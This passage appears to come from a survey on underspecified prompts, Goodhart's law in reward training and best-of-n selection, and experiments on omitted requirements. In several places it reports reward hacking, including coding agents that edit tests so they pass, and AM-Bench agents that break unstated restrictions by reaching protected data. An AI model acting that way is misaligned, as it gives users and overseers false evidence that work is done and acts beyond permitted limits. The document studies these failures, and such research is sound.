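The result changes if the scoring is occasionally badly wrong. An error ten times the usual size practically never happens under a normal distribution, but such errors are only rare under a power law, which has a "heavier tail".

Suppose quality always lies between 0 and 1, while errors follow a power law. To score 50, a perfect output would need an error of 49 and a worthless one an error of 50. These errors are about equally rare, so a score of 50 is almost no evidence of quality. The expected quality at that score is close to 0.5, the average for an output picked at random. At lower scores, quality still affects which outputs score well, so expected quality first rises as selection gets stricter and then falls back to the average.

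El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot this rise and fall for a proxy whose overall correlation with the goal is about 0.99999, so a proxy that is excellent by ordinary standards can still fail at the extreme. By their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors, a user whose proxy has a correlation of 0.9 can safely narrow the choice to about the top 49% of outputs, but no further. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

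Selection keeps working if quality has a heavier tail than the errors, because a few outputs are then outstanding and the highest scores mostly go to them. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) similarly concludes that, for problems with checkable answers, picking the best of many samples can keep improving accuracy even when scores have a heavy tail, as long as correct answers dominate that tail.

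These calculations assume that the errors are unrelated to quality, which is doubtful for prompts. A rater who sometimes gives top marks to a confident fabrication, but never to a modest correct answer, makes larger errors on worse outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of this kind in which expected quality falls without limit as selection gets stricter, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

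Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption altogether. For normal distributions, they find that the expected quality of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (Var(G) + c) / (Var(G) + Var(e) + 2c)

where c is the covariance between quality and error. It is negative when the score tends to overrate bad outputs and underrate good ones. With equal variances and c = 0, the formula gives m/2 again. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect in this case, but they require quality to vary more than error. Without that condition, the formula can turn negative. If Var(G) = 1, Var(e) = 4 and c = −1.5, it gives −m/4, so higher scores mean lower quality even though no tail is heavy. A scorer with a strong enough liking for long answers could have this effect if the extra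 length made the answers worse.

In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly on low-quality outputs, so strict selection drives expected quality down to its minimum instead of back to the average. Quality falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, contrary to the usual warning about heavy tails. One therefore needs to know which outputs a scorer overrates, as well as how often it makes huge mistakes.

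| Quality and error | Expected quality as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|
| Independent, both normal | Keeps rising, but by less than the score |
| Independent; quality between 0 and 1, exponential error | Rises, then levels off |
| Independent; quality between 0 and 1, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average |
| Exponential quality, heavy-tailed error concentrated on poor outputs | Eventually falls to its minimum |
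| Worst case in El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Eventually falls without limit |

These papers don't use a consistent sign for the error, which matters when comparing them. Majka and El-Mhamdi write G = M + ξ when they set up their model but M = G + ξ in their results. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, define the gap as the goal minus the proxy, so an overrated output has a negative gap. A heavy upper tail signals danger if the error is the proxy minus the goal, but if it is the goal minus the proxy, the same tail means that the proxy sometimes badly underrates good work.

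### Requirements that the prompt omits

In the calculations above, the proxy is a noisy measure of the whole goal. A prompt more often covers part of the goal and leaves out the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), model this situation with a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. They assume that:

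- the human always prefers more of each attribute;
- the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, so beyond some point more of one means less of another;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the robot's objective rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the others;
- the robot keeps making changes until its objective can go no higher.

If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resource on a listed attribute and raise its objective, so the process would not have settled.

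Their example is a recommendation system whose owner values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. A balanced system could give each a value of 5, for a total of 20. If the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.

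A second, more alarming theorem in the same paper shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. It assumes a condition called compactness, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth objects that the result depends heavily on the proviso about omitted attributes. In Neth's example, someone values happiness and beauty equally, neither can go below zero, and the objective includes only happiness. Optimising it produces 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, its total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it started with 2 of each, its total rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

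Neth also points out that compactness rules out any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail on such scales too. Neth's simpler condition is that some omitted attribute matters so much that any possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimisation must then eventually make things worse than they were at the start, although the result doesn't show how soon.

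The same reasoning applies to a prompt such as "Summarise this study on one page and fit in as many findings as you can." The page is the shared resource, and the user also wants the findings explained but hasn't said so. If the model starts from a balanced draft and keeps replacing explanation with findings, it will produce a list that nobody can follow. But a draft full of padding might improve under the same instruction. Neth's numbers fit this example if findings stand in for happiness and explanation for beauty.

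The wording "as many as you can" matters because it gives the model no point at which to stop. "Include the three main findings" sets one, so once the draft has them, cutting more of the explanation doesn't satisfy the instruction any better. Many requirements in prompts have a similar stopping point.

Many omitted requirements also don't compete with the listed ones. In the TODO app example, saving the list on the user's device doesn't make due dates harder to support. A model may still save the list to an online account, but that would be its default rather than a result of optimisation. The theorem is more relevant to limited resources such as length, screen space, running time and cost, where using more for one requirement leaves less for another.

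Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two solutions within their model. The robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, or the human can keep revising the objective. When a user asks for an edit, adding "change nothing else" is an attempt to hold the rest constant, and sending follow-up messages is a form of revision. Neth replies that holding attributes constant is hard when nobody can measure them, and that the proof for revision assumes the human can measure how much each attribute matters at each stage. A less demanding strategy is to stop when the result seems to be getting worse and write a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether the result is improving, which someone reading successive drafts often has.

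### Where the pressure comes from

When a model writes one answer to one prompt, the software doesn't compare complete answers by score, so the results about strict selection barely apply. Most of the selection pressure comes from other stages.

One of these is training. Wang and colleagues describe three common sources of reward: a model that developers have trained to predict which answers people prefer, the judgments of another AI, and automatic checks such as unit tests, which run a program to see whether it behaves as expected. In each case training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With human feedback, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so training aims to maximise

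average reward − β × distance from the original model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The proxy here is the reward, not the user's prompt. Long answers, flattery and an authoritative tone can all earn approval without making an answer more useful. A user who asks for 100 words and receives 300 may be seeing the effect of raters who liked longer answers months earlier.

In the best-known experiment on this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised against an imperfect reward model and found that performance under a stronger, "gold-standard" reward model could eventually fall. This happened both in training and in best-of-n sampling, where the software generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises their finding.

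Best-of-n sampling applies pressure when the model is used, and this can go wrong. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) considers one prompt with three possible outputs. A good one appears 49% of the time, with a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62. A mediocre one also appears 49% of the time, with a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but a superficial feature raises its score to 0.64, the highest of the three. The paper uses the example to explain training, but it also applies to best-of-n, which would select the third output whenever it was among the samples.

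| Samples to choose from | Chance of returning the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

A few samples help, because they usually include the good output and seldom include the overrated one. With 100 samples, the overrated output almost always appears, and it is selected whenever it appears.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their abstract calls the rise and fall "inevitable", but the theorem also allows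 steady improvement.

The pressure from best-of-n grows slowly because the distance from the original model increases roughly with the logarithm of n. Going from 10 samples to 100 adds about as much distance as going from 1 to 10. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this slow growth lets best-of-n avoid the most severe failures for a broad class of reward distributions. Training with a distance penalty lacks this protection. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarise an earlier result showing that when rewards have a heavy tail, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high reward, a small penalty and low true quality.

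Retrying until the tests pass is a third source of pressure. Suppose half of all attempts at a program are correct and 1% are wrong but pass the tests. If correct programs always pass, retrying delivers a correct program about 98% of the time. On a harder task, say 1% of attempts are correct and another 1% are wrong but pass. Retrying then delivers a correct program only half the time. That is still far better than the 1% chance from a single unchecked attempt, but a pass is much weaker evidence of correctness than it was on the easier task.

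Those figures assume that each retry starts afresh. An agent that reads the error messages can use them to guide its search, and it may find changes that do nothing except satisfy the tests. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* mentions a coding agent that might edit the tests themselves.

### Loopholes and wilful misunderstanding

*Genies, lawyers, and smart-asses* (2024), a commentary on the article by John and colleagues in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, disputes that a misused request is a failed measure. It argues that their framework leaves out people who misunderstand on purpose. For example, a parent tells a child to put the tablet down, and the child puts it on the table and keeps watching. The parent was clear and had not replaced a complicated goal with a convenient number. The child understood the goal but interpreted the words in a way that avoided it.

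The commentary treats words as clues to a goal that the listener has to infer. On this view, "bring me rat tails" was a clue rather than a separate goal, because most people could infer from it that the officials wanted fewer rats. Someone determined to misunderstand could twist "kill all the rats" just as easily.

This leads to different advice, because a long list of caveats may only give more loopholes to a listener who is looking for them. Saying "you know what I mean" instead appeals to what both sides already understand, though it would have no effect on a machine that simply maximises a fixed formula.

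John and colleagues had argued that proxies can fail without any intention to cheat. In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (2024), their response to the commentaries, they maintain that the varied cases share one core phenomenon. Some evidence suggests that intention matters in human cases. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) describe loopholes as a way to avoid openly refusing, and cite earlier work in which adults and children thought that using a loophole would have milder consequences than refusing. This motive makes sense for a child, but we would need separate evidence for it in a language model.

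Language models don't fit either account neatly. They interpret a prompt much as a listener would, so the objection is right that a prompt isn't a number for them to maximise. But developers have also trained them on numerical rewards. Suppose a model can explain that "make the tests pass" means "fix the program", but edits the tests anyway. Its behavior looks like the child's, since it can state the intended goal. The cause could still be a training reward that counted passing tests regardless of how the model made them pass. In that case the failed proxy is the reward, and the user's prompt may have been clear.

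### Whether misspecification is inevitable

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that no training objective can fully capture what a developer wants. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided, so nobody can write them out as an explicit function. A function learned from people's judgments is also inexact, and individuals may not even have consistent preferences for it to match. Even a perfect objective would not guarantee a perfect model, because training uses finite data, finite models and imperfect optimisation.

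Maier and colleagues regard the harmful form of Goodhart's law as a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between objective and intent can grow in any of the many directions that the objective leaves open. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, since that would require a mathematical description of the goal that people cannot specify. They therefore call for a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

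The claim that some mismatch is inevitable is convincing, and it holds for prompts as well as training objectives. But a mismatch can be harmless. In the normal case above, selection still helps even though the proxy is wrong about nearly every output. The claim that mismatch is harmful by default is weaker, because if nobody can know how the errors are distributed, nobody can know that the distribution is a harmful one. Maier and colleagues also acknowledge that the proofs they rely on cover only specific families of distributions.

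People can also often recognise whether an output meets a goal they can't specify. A user who could never list every acceptable TODO app can usually tell whether a particular one will do. A developer can therefore ask people to judge samples during optimisation and stop when their ratings start to fall. This works less well when a failure is hard to see, such as a subtle security flaw, or when one bad output does irreversible damage before anyone judges it.

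### Which of the three problems the law explains

Goodhart's law explains misalignment better than it explains underspecification or unpredictability, but it covers only cases where training or repeated selection has favoured outputs that score well over outputs that do what the user clearly asked. If a model misses a 100-word limit because it counts badly, the law doesn't explain the failure.

Underspecification can occur without optimisation, as when a model picks at random among the TODO apps that fit a five-word prompt. Goodhart's law doesn't explain why people leave requirements out, which has more to do with ordinary habits of conversation. It does imply that an omission does more damage when the missing requirement competes with a listed one that is being optimised hard. It may also help explain some defaults, because training favours whatever raters tended to like, which may not be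 what a particular user wants.

Goodhart's law explains very little about unpredictability. Random sampling, changes in batch size and small differences in wording all make outputs vary, even when no proxy is involved. Strong selection can even make results more predictable. In the example above, choosing from 100 samples returns the same bad answer 87% of the time. A user may still be surprised the first time, since it is hard to know in advance how much selection is too much.

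An experimenter can check for a Goodhart effect at the time of use by changing the amount of selection. They could run the same prompt with 1, 4, 20 and 100 samples and have the user judge the highest-scoring output from each run without seeing its score. If these outputs get worse as the number of samples grows, the scoring is at fault. If the output is just as bad with a single sample, selection isn't the cause, and the fault could lie in the prompt, the model's abilities or optimization pressure during training.

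## Experiments on what models do when requirements are missing

An experimenter can measure how much an omission harms the output by writing a complete request, deleting part of it, giving the model the shortened version, and checking the output against the complete one. If the output still meets the deleted requirement, the model's default happened to suit the imagined user.

*What Prompts Don't Say*, by a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, contains the most detailed experiment of this kind on ordinary prompts. The team released the paper in May 2025 and published it at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

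### Sixty requirements, half of them left out

The team chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and collected 20 requirements for each. About a third came from prompts that developers had already published. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, generated the others, either by listing ways the task could go wrong or by identifying what the outputs of smaller models lacked. The team kept a requirement if at least one human annotator marked it as important. The travel requirements, for example, include mentioning visa rules and warning about weather that could rule out an activity on the traveller's dates.

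Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. The team arranged the requirements in a circle and gave each prompt 10 consecutive ones, moving the starting point one place each time, so each requirement appeared in 10 prompts and was omitted from the other 10. This let them compare how well the models met each requirement when it was stated and when it was omitted. They ran the prompts on GPT-4o, on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B and on o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before it answers.

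Short programs checked simple requirements such as length. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, checked the rest by following a written plan for judging each output. A person reviewed 1,095 of the verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

Omitting a requirement lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of combinations of requirement, model and prompt, outputs still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 44.7% for o3-mini, about a fifth higher than for Llama.

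### Which omissions do no harm

The 41.1% average hides large differences between kinds of requirement.

| Kind of requirement | Cases in which models reliably met it without being told |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every output | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' prompts | 65.2% |
| Brainstormed by GPT-4o | 40.0% |
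| Found by looking for faults in outputs | 21.5% |

Models usually opened with a summary or avoided special characters even when not told to. The researchers think developers have trained models to do these things by default because so many users want them. A weather warning is harder to supply unprompted because it matters only for certain places and dates. However, the format figure is based on only five of the 60 requirements (8.3%).

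The overall figure of 41% also depends on where the requirements came from. The requirements in the last row were listed because smaller models had failed to meet them, so it isn't surprising that other models often failed too. A list taken entirely from developers' prompts would have given about 65%. The ranking of the kinds of requirement is therefore more informative than the average.

Only 14.3% of the requirements in developers' prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the whole list. The developers seem to have used much of their prompts to request things the models would have done anyway, and to have left out the cases where the models needed instructions.

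Each task had 100 test inputs, so a model could fail on at most two and still meet the 98% threshold. A checking model that misjudges a couple of outputs could move a requirement across that threshold. The average drop of 22.6% doesn't depend on a threshold, so it's the more reliable of the two main results.

Even good defaults leave many outputs with at least one fault. Suppose a prompt omits ten requirements and the model meets each of them 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that an output meets all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the model meets each one 98% of the time, the chance is 82%. If it meets nine of them 98% of the time but the tenth only half the time, the chance falls to 42%, so one poor default can roughly halve the share of faultless outputs. Real failures probably cluster. For example, a very short answer may miss several requirements at once. In the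 first case, clustering would raise the share of faultless outputs above 35%, though never above 90%.

Developers may also take a long time to notice an omission. If p is the chance that a given output reveals the problem, a developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing it at least once must inspect

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

outputs. The paper's example is a requirement that applies to 20% of inputs and that the model violates half the time when it applies. Then p is 0.1, and N is about 29. If the developer notices only half of the violations, N rises to 59. Somebody who tries a new prompt on five examples will probably miss a requirement like this.

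A default can also change when the provider updates the model. The team compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, and found that compliance fell by more than 20% after an update for 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 release of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May release.

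The researchers later repeated the work with health advice and lesson planning. Models met stated requirements 83.6% of the time and omitted ones 59.5% of the time. They reliably met omitted requirements in 25.1% of cases, well below the original 41.1%, which again suggests that this figure depends on the list of requirements. The researchers report that the overall pattern also held for the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

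### The cost of stating everything

Models follow each requirement less reliably when a prompt lists many of them, so stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. At those rates, a typical GPT-4o output misses about three of the 19 requirements, and a typical Llama output misses about four.

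Stating one requirement sometimes made models less likely to meet another. *What Prompts Don't Say* counts this as a conflict when success on the other requirement drops by more than 5%, and finds conflicts in about 11.4% of pairs. For instance, asking for a description of error handling made it harder to keep an explanation accessible to people with little coding knowledge. Success also fell on some requirements without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3% when the list grew from one requirement to 19.

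The paper calls stating everything an "anti-pattern", but its figures support only the narrower claim that it is wasteful to state what the model would do anyway, because this lengthens the list and gains nothing. In the repeat on health advice and lesson planning, success on stated requirements fell from 95.0% with one requirement to 78.5% with 19, still far above the 59.5% for omitted requirements. On average, then, a requirement was more likely to be met in a crowded prompt than when it was left out.

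Newer models also follow a smaller share of their instructions as the list gets longer. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, gave three models between 1 and 20 instructions at a time, such as "use the word therefore" or "stay under 50 words", and checked the results with a program. All three models followed about 96% of instructions when given one, and between 82% and 85% when given five. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

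Those last figures exaggerate the problem, because Anand and Chattaraj drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22 without removing contradictions. Fifteen pairs in the pool are impossible to satisfy together, such as a limit of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random set of 20 contains about 12 of those pairs on average, so no model could have scored 100%. One instruction, to answer in the data format JSON, conflicts with nine others. A model that obeys it must break any of those nine that are also in the set, while a model that ignores it breaks only that one instruction. This might explain part of GPT-5-mini's low score, since in one of the paper's examples it obeyed the JSON instruction and so failed four others.

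Contradictions can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), each rule was to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so no two rules could conflict. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 such rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. Kutomanov also reviews earlier studies that used more instructions. IFScale, a 2025 test, asked 20 models for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. With all 500, the best model included 68% of them. In a 2026 study by Eliav, five models almost always broke at least one rule once there were 80.

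These prompts contain many more requirements than most people's do. A user with six requirements can usually just state them. The results matter more to companies that add a line to their standing instructions each time something goes wrong.

### Agents and the rules nobody mentioned

When a request omits a requirement, a model writing a product description produces worse text, but an agent can also take an action the user would have forbidden. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 computer tasks, such as setting a directory's access permissions. Each task had one complete request and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were either ambiguous or missing. The study ran five models from 2026 (two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, plus GLM-5.3) three times on each request in each of four harnesses (programs that manage a model's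 context and run its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
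| Missing restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, most agents failed to finish, through little fault of their own. In one task, the complete request was for a file's line count, and the incomplete one named the file without specifying what to produce. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was counted as failing to finish.

The results for missing restrictions are more worrying, because a user who checked only the final file would have seen nothing wrong. Agents completed as many tasks as they did with full instructions, but they kept to the intended restrictions in fewer than one run in twenty. They almost always obeyed the same restrictions when the request stated them, so leaving them out caused the violations.

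Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that could reach protected information or act outside the task's limits, so their results don't show that agents break unstated rules 95% of the time in ordinary work. Some of the violations may also be misalignment, because a sensible person would have kept away from the protected material without a warning. Others may be reasonable guesses about a rule that nobody could have known, but both kinds are scored the same way.

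Omitting information did more damage than making it ambiguous for all three kinds of information. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) suggests one reason. A careful reader can spot an ambiguity because the request contains the competing readings, but nothing in the text shows that something was left out. A simpler reason is that an ambiguous sentence still carries some information. The agent can at least infer from "Write a suitable summary of this file" that the user wants a summary.

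Performance on complete requests was a poor predictor of performance on incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 versions had the highest success with complete requests but the lowest average success across the six incomplete versions of the requests. A company that tested these models only with complete requests could therefore choose the wrong one for customers who write short requests.

### Building without asking

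The agents in AM-Bench got no answers to their questions. *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a task where asking would have helped, building websites for a simulated user. At each step an agent could ask the user a question, write code, inspect the site in a browser or submit the result. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, played the user. It had a complete specification but revealed only what the agent asked about.

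Wang and colleagues took 101 websites and rewrote the request for each in four ways, which they linked to breaches of Grice's maxims of conversation. One simulated user gives only the bare request, without details such as colours and layout (Quantity). Another buries the requirements in irrelevant chatter (Relation). A third describes the site in vague, emotional terms (Manner), and a fourth gives contradictory information (Quality). GPT-5-mini then tested each finished site against a checklist that gave more weight to complicated features.

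All nine models did best with the rambling user and worst with the terse one. The top-scoring model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus, scored 53.7% on the weighted checklist for rambling requests and 26.5% for terse ones. For the other models, the gap ranged from 12 to 26 points. Extra chatter did less harm than missing facts, so users unsure whether a detail matters would do better to include it, at least in requests of this length.

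The agents scored low on sparse requests even though they could have asked for the missing details. They asked few questions. Qwen3.6-Plus asked 0.01 per task, or about one for every hundred websites. GPT-4.1-mini asked the most, at 0.94 per task, but this didn't make up for its weaker coding, and it scored only 29.4% overall. For every model, fewer than 40% of the questions uncovered a hidden requirement.

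The agents often built things nobody had requested instead, on 62.4% of Qwen3.6-Plus's sites and 23.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's. Wang and colleagues call these extras hallucinations and suggest that models write more code to compensate for missing requirements. The label may be too harsh, because anything the specification doesn't mention counts as a fault, and a real customer might welcome an extra such as a contact form. The turn limit may also have discouraged questions, since each agent had between 15 and 25 steps in total.

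A model can fill a gap in a request in the same wrong way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives the example of a request for a function that returns the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The request doesn't define "maximum" for such a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote a function that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the function was meant to return the largest whole number.

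Richter and Papadakis asked each of three coding models for ten programs per task and ran them to see whether they behaved alike. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, all ten programs agreed and were wrong for 10–11% of the original descriptions. When the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, this happened for 23–55% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Contradictory descriptions had some of the highest rates, so the top of the range overstates the effect of omissions alone.

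The effect almost disappeared on a set of harder competition problems, whose descriptions include sample inputs and outputs. An example can settle a point that the wording leaves open, and it takes little effort to write, especially for someone who knows what the result should look like but can't easily state the rule.

### Omissions taken from real questions

In most of these experiments, the experimenters decided what to leave out. If real users omit different things, the measured losses may be too high or too low. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first looked at what people had left out. Over two weeks, they collected conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. They compared the first and last versions of each question that a researcher had rewritten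 after seeing an answer.

In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version of the question included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked details of scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked precise technical terms, and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. Some lacked more than one kind. The sample is narrow, with only three people from technical fields, but they made these omissions themselves.

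The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing test sets. For instance, they removed the scope from a question about which countries adopted home delivery of HIV medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic by leaving out the pandemic. Asked which of two questions a person had written, GPT-4o could tell the researchers' original questions from the team's rewritten ones only slightly better than by guessing.

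Answers to the incomplete questions covered less of what the full question asked for. Removing the scope or the technical terms usually caused a clear loss of coverage, while removing preferences often made no significant difference. The sources that the agents cited supported their claims about as often as before, so a reader who checked the references could still miss that the report answered a broader question.

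The three agents, one of which used GPT-5.4, mostly showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, those answers lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps an agent notices may be the worst ones. If so, stating an assumption doesn't cause the loss, and it still lets the reader see what the agent assumed.

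Fewer of the words in the agents' search queries also came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agents had read. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents fill gaps with what they learned in training. The agents moved between topics more often and found more new documents, but made no more use of those documents in later searches.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using GPT-5.1 to turn incomplete questions for models that handle images into self-contained ones. This avoids inventing omissions, but it relies on GPT-5.1 to infer what the person meant.

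Most of these tests use a model to judge the answers, which is a weakness. In a 2025 study by Harada and co-authors, described by Kutomanov, a judge model rated 65.7% of answers to prompts with ten instructions as following all ten, while a program rated only 21.3% that way. Comparisons between complete and incomplete requests are more reliable than absolute scores, because a judge that wrongly passes answers raises the scores for both. The comparisons can still mislead if the judge wrongly passes some kinds of answer more often than others.

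### What a picture has to fill in

*Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran, 2022) is an early analysis of what text leaves open for an image model. For example, a writer can mention a man counting money in a car without saying which country he is in, but an artist who draws the scene realistically has to choose a currency, a number plate and a side for the steering wheel. The paper is conceptual, with sample pictures from Google's Parti model, so it contains no failure rates.

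Hutchinson and colleagues list several kinds of gap in descriptions of scenes. These descriptions leave out what people take for granted, such as that the people in a scene are wearing clothes. They imply objects without naming them ("a monkey cutting a cake" needs something to cut with). They rely on local knowledge, such as what breakfast looks like in a particular country. They also seldom mention the visual style, the camera angle or which way somebody is facing.

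When a prompt doesn't specify a detail, a model is likely to follow patterns in its training data. An image model given "a boss addressing workers" may draw a man, although the prompt doesn't mention gender. A text model can write about the boss without mentioning gender. Image models have less room to do this, though they could leave the boss's gender partly open by drawing a stick figure or a figure seen from behind.

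Image models also produce a picture when they can't interpret the words in a prompt. Simonen, Kiviniemi and Oppenlaender (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, gave Midjourney 6.1 prompts it was unlikely to be able to interpret, including made-up names, misspelt words, web addresses and Finnish nouns. They sorted the resulting 440 images by eye and found ten that recurred across unrelated prompts. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", was a portrait of a woman combined with a bird.

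These prompts weren't necessarily underspecified. "Hevonen" is Finnish for horse, so a Finnish reader would know what to draw. The model couldn't use that requirement, so the result was much the same as if the user had left it out.

Part of the repetition arose because the researchers used one fixed seed, the number that determines the random noise an image starts from. When they changed the seed, the same prompt gave different pictures that shared only some themes, such as women and birds. Ordinary users would find the pattern harder to recognise, because their seed changes each time. Version 6.0 gave the same default images as 6.1, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones.

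In longer prompts the default images disappeared, because the model followed the words it knew and sometimes ignored the rest. An ignored word can be harder to notice than a strange portrait. Simonen and colleagues generated a picture from a prompt for a photo of a woman in a white dress with a "greagoft", a meaningless word, on her head. They then showed 30 people the picture with a prompt that said "raven" instead. People still rated their satisfaction at 5.2 out of 7 on average, because something in the picture could pass for a raven. When "greagoft" replaced "leaves and flowers" in another prompt, the difference was easier to see and the average rating was 2.7. There was only one picture of each kind, so the ratings could reflect the pictures as much as the missing words.

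## Experiments on variation between runs, wordings and versions

Two models with the same average success rate of 60% can be very different to work with. One may succeed every time on six requests in ten and fail every time on the other four, so its users can learn which requests to avoid. On most requests, the other may succeed in only about six runs out of ten, so its users can't know in advance whether a particular run will work.

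*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Philippe Laban and three colleagues at Microsoft and Salesforce, compares how models perform when they get a complete request in one message and when they get the same information a piece at a time. It measures both average performance and variation. The team released the paper in May 2025. The version published in 2026 won a Best Paper Award at ICLR, a machine learning conference, according to Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation* (2026).

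### The same request, whole and in pieces

The team took 600 instructions from existing test sets and split each one into pieces. The instructions covered six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising sets of documents.

One of the maths problems is about Jay, who wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The split version has five pieces:

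1. the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for the fight;
2. his opponent, who is his sister;
3. the 20 snowballs he makes each hour;
4. the 60 snowballs he wants;
5. the 2 that melt every 15 minutes.

Each model received three versions of every instruction. The first was the original wording in a single message. The second, a control, listed all the pieces of the instruction as bullet points in a single message. In the third, a user simulated by GPT-4o-mini revealed at most one piece per message. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to be lazy and to pick whichever piece suited the conversation so far. A conversation ended when the model gave a right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, and the model was scored on its best attempt. This favoured the conversations, because the single messages allowed only one attempt.

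The team ran each version ten times on 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made more than 200,000 simulated conversations. For each instruction they calculated three measures from the ten scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- average performance is the mean score;
- aptitude is the 90th percentile, or roughly the score in a good run;
- unreliability is the 90th percentile minus the 10th, or the gap between a good run and a bad one.

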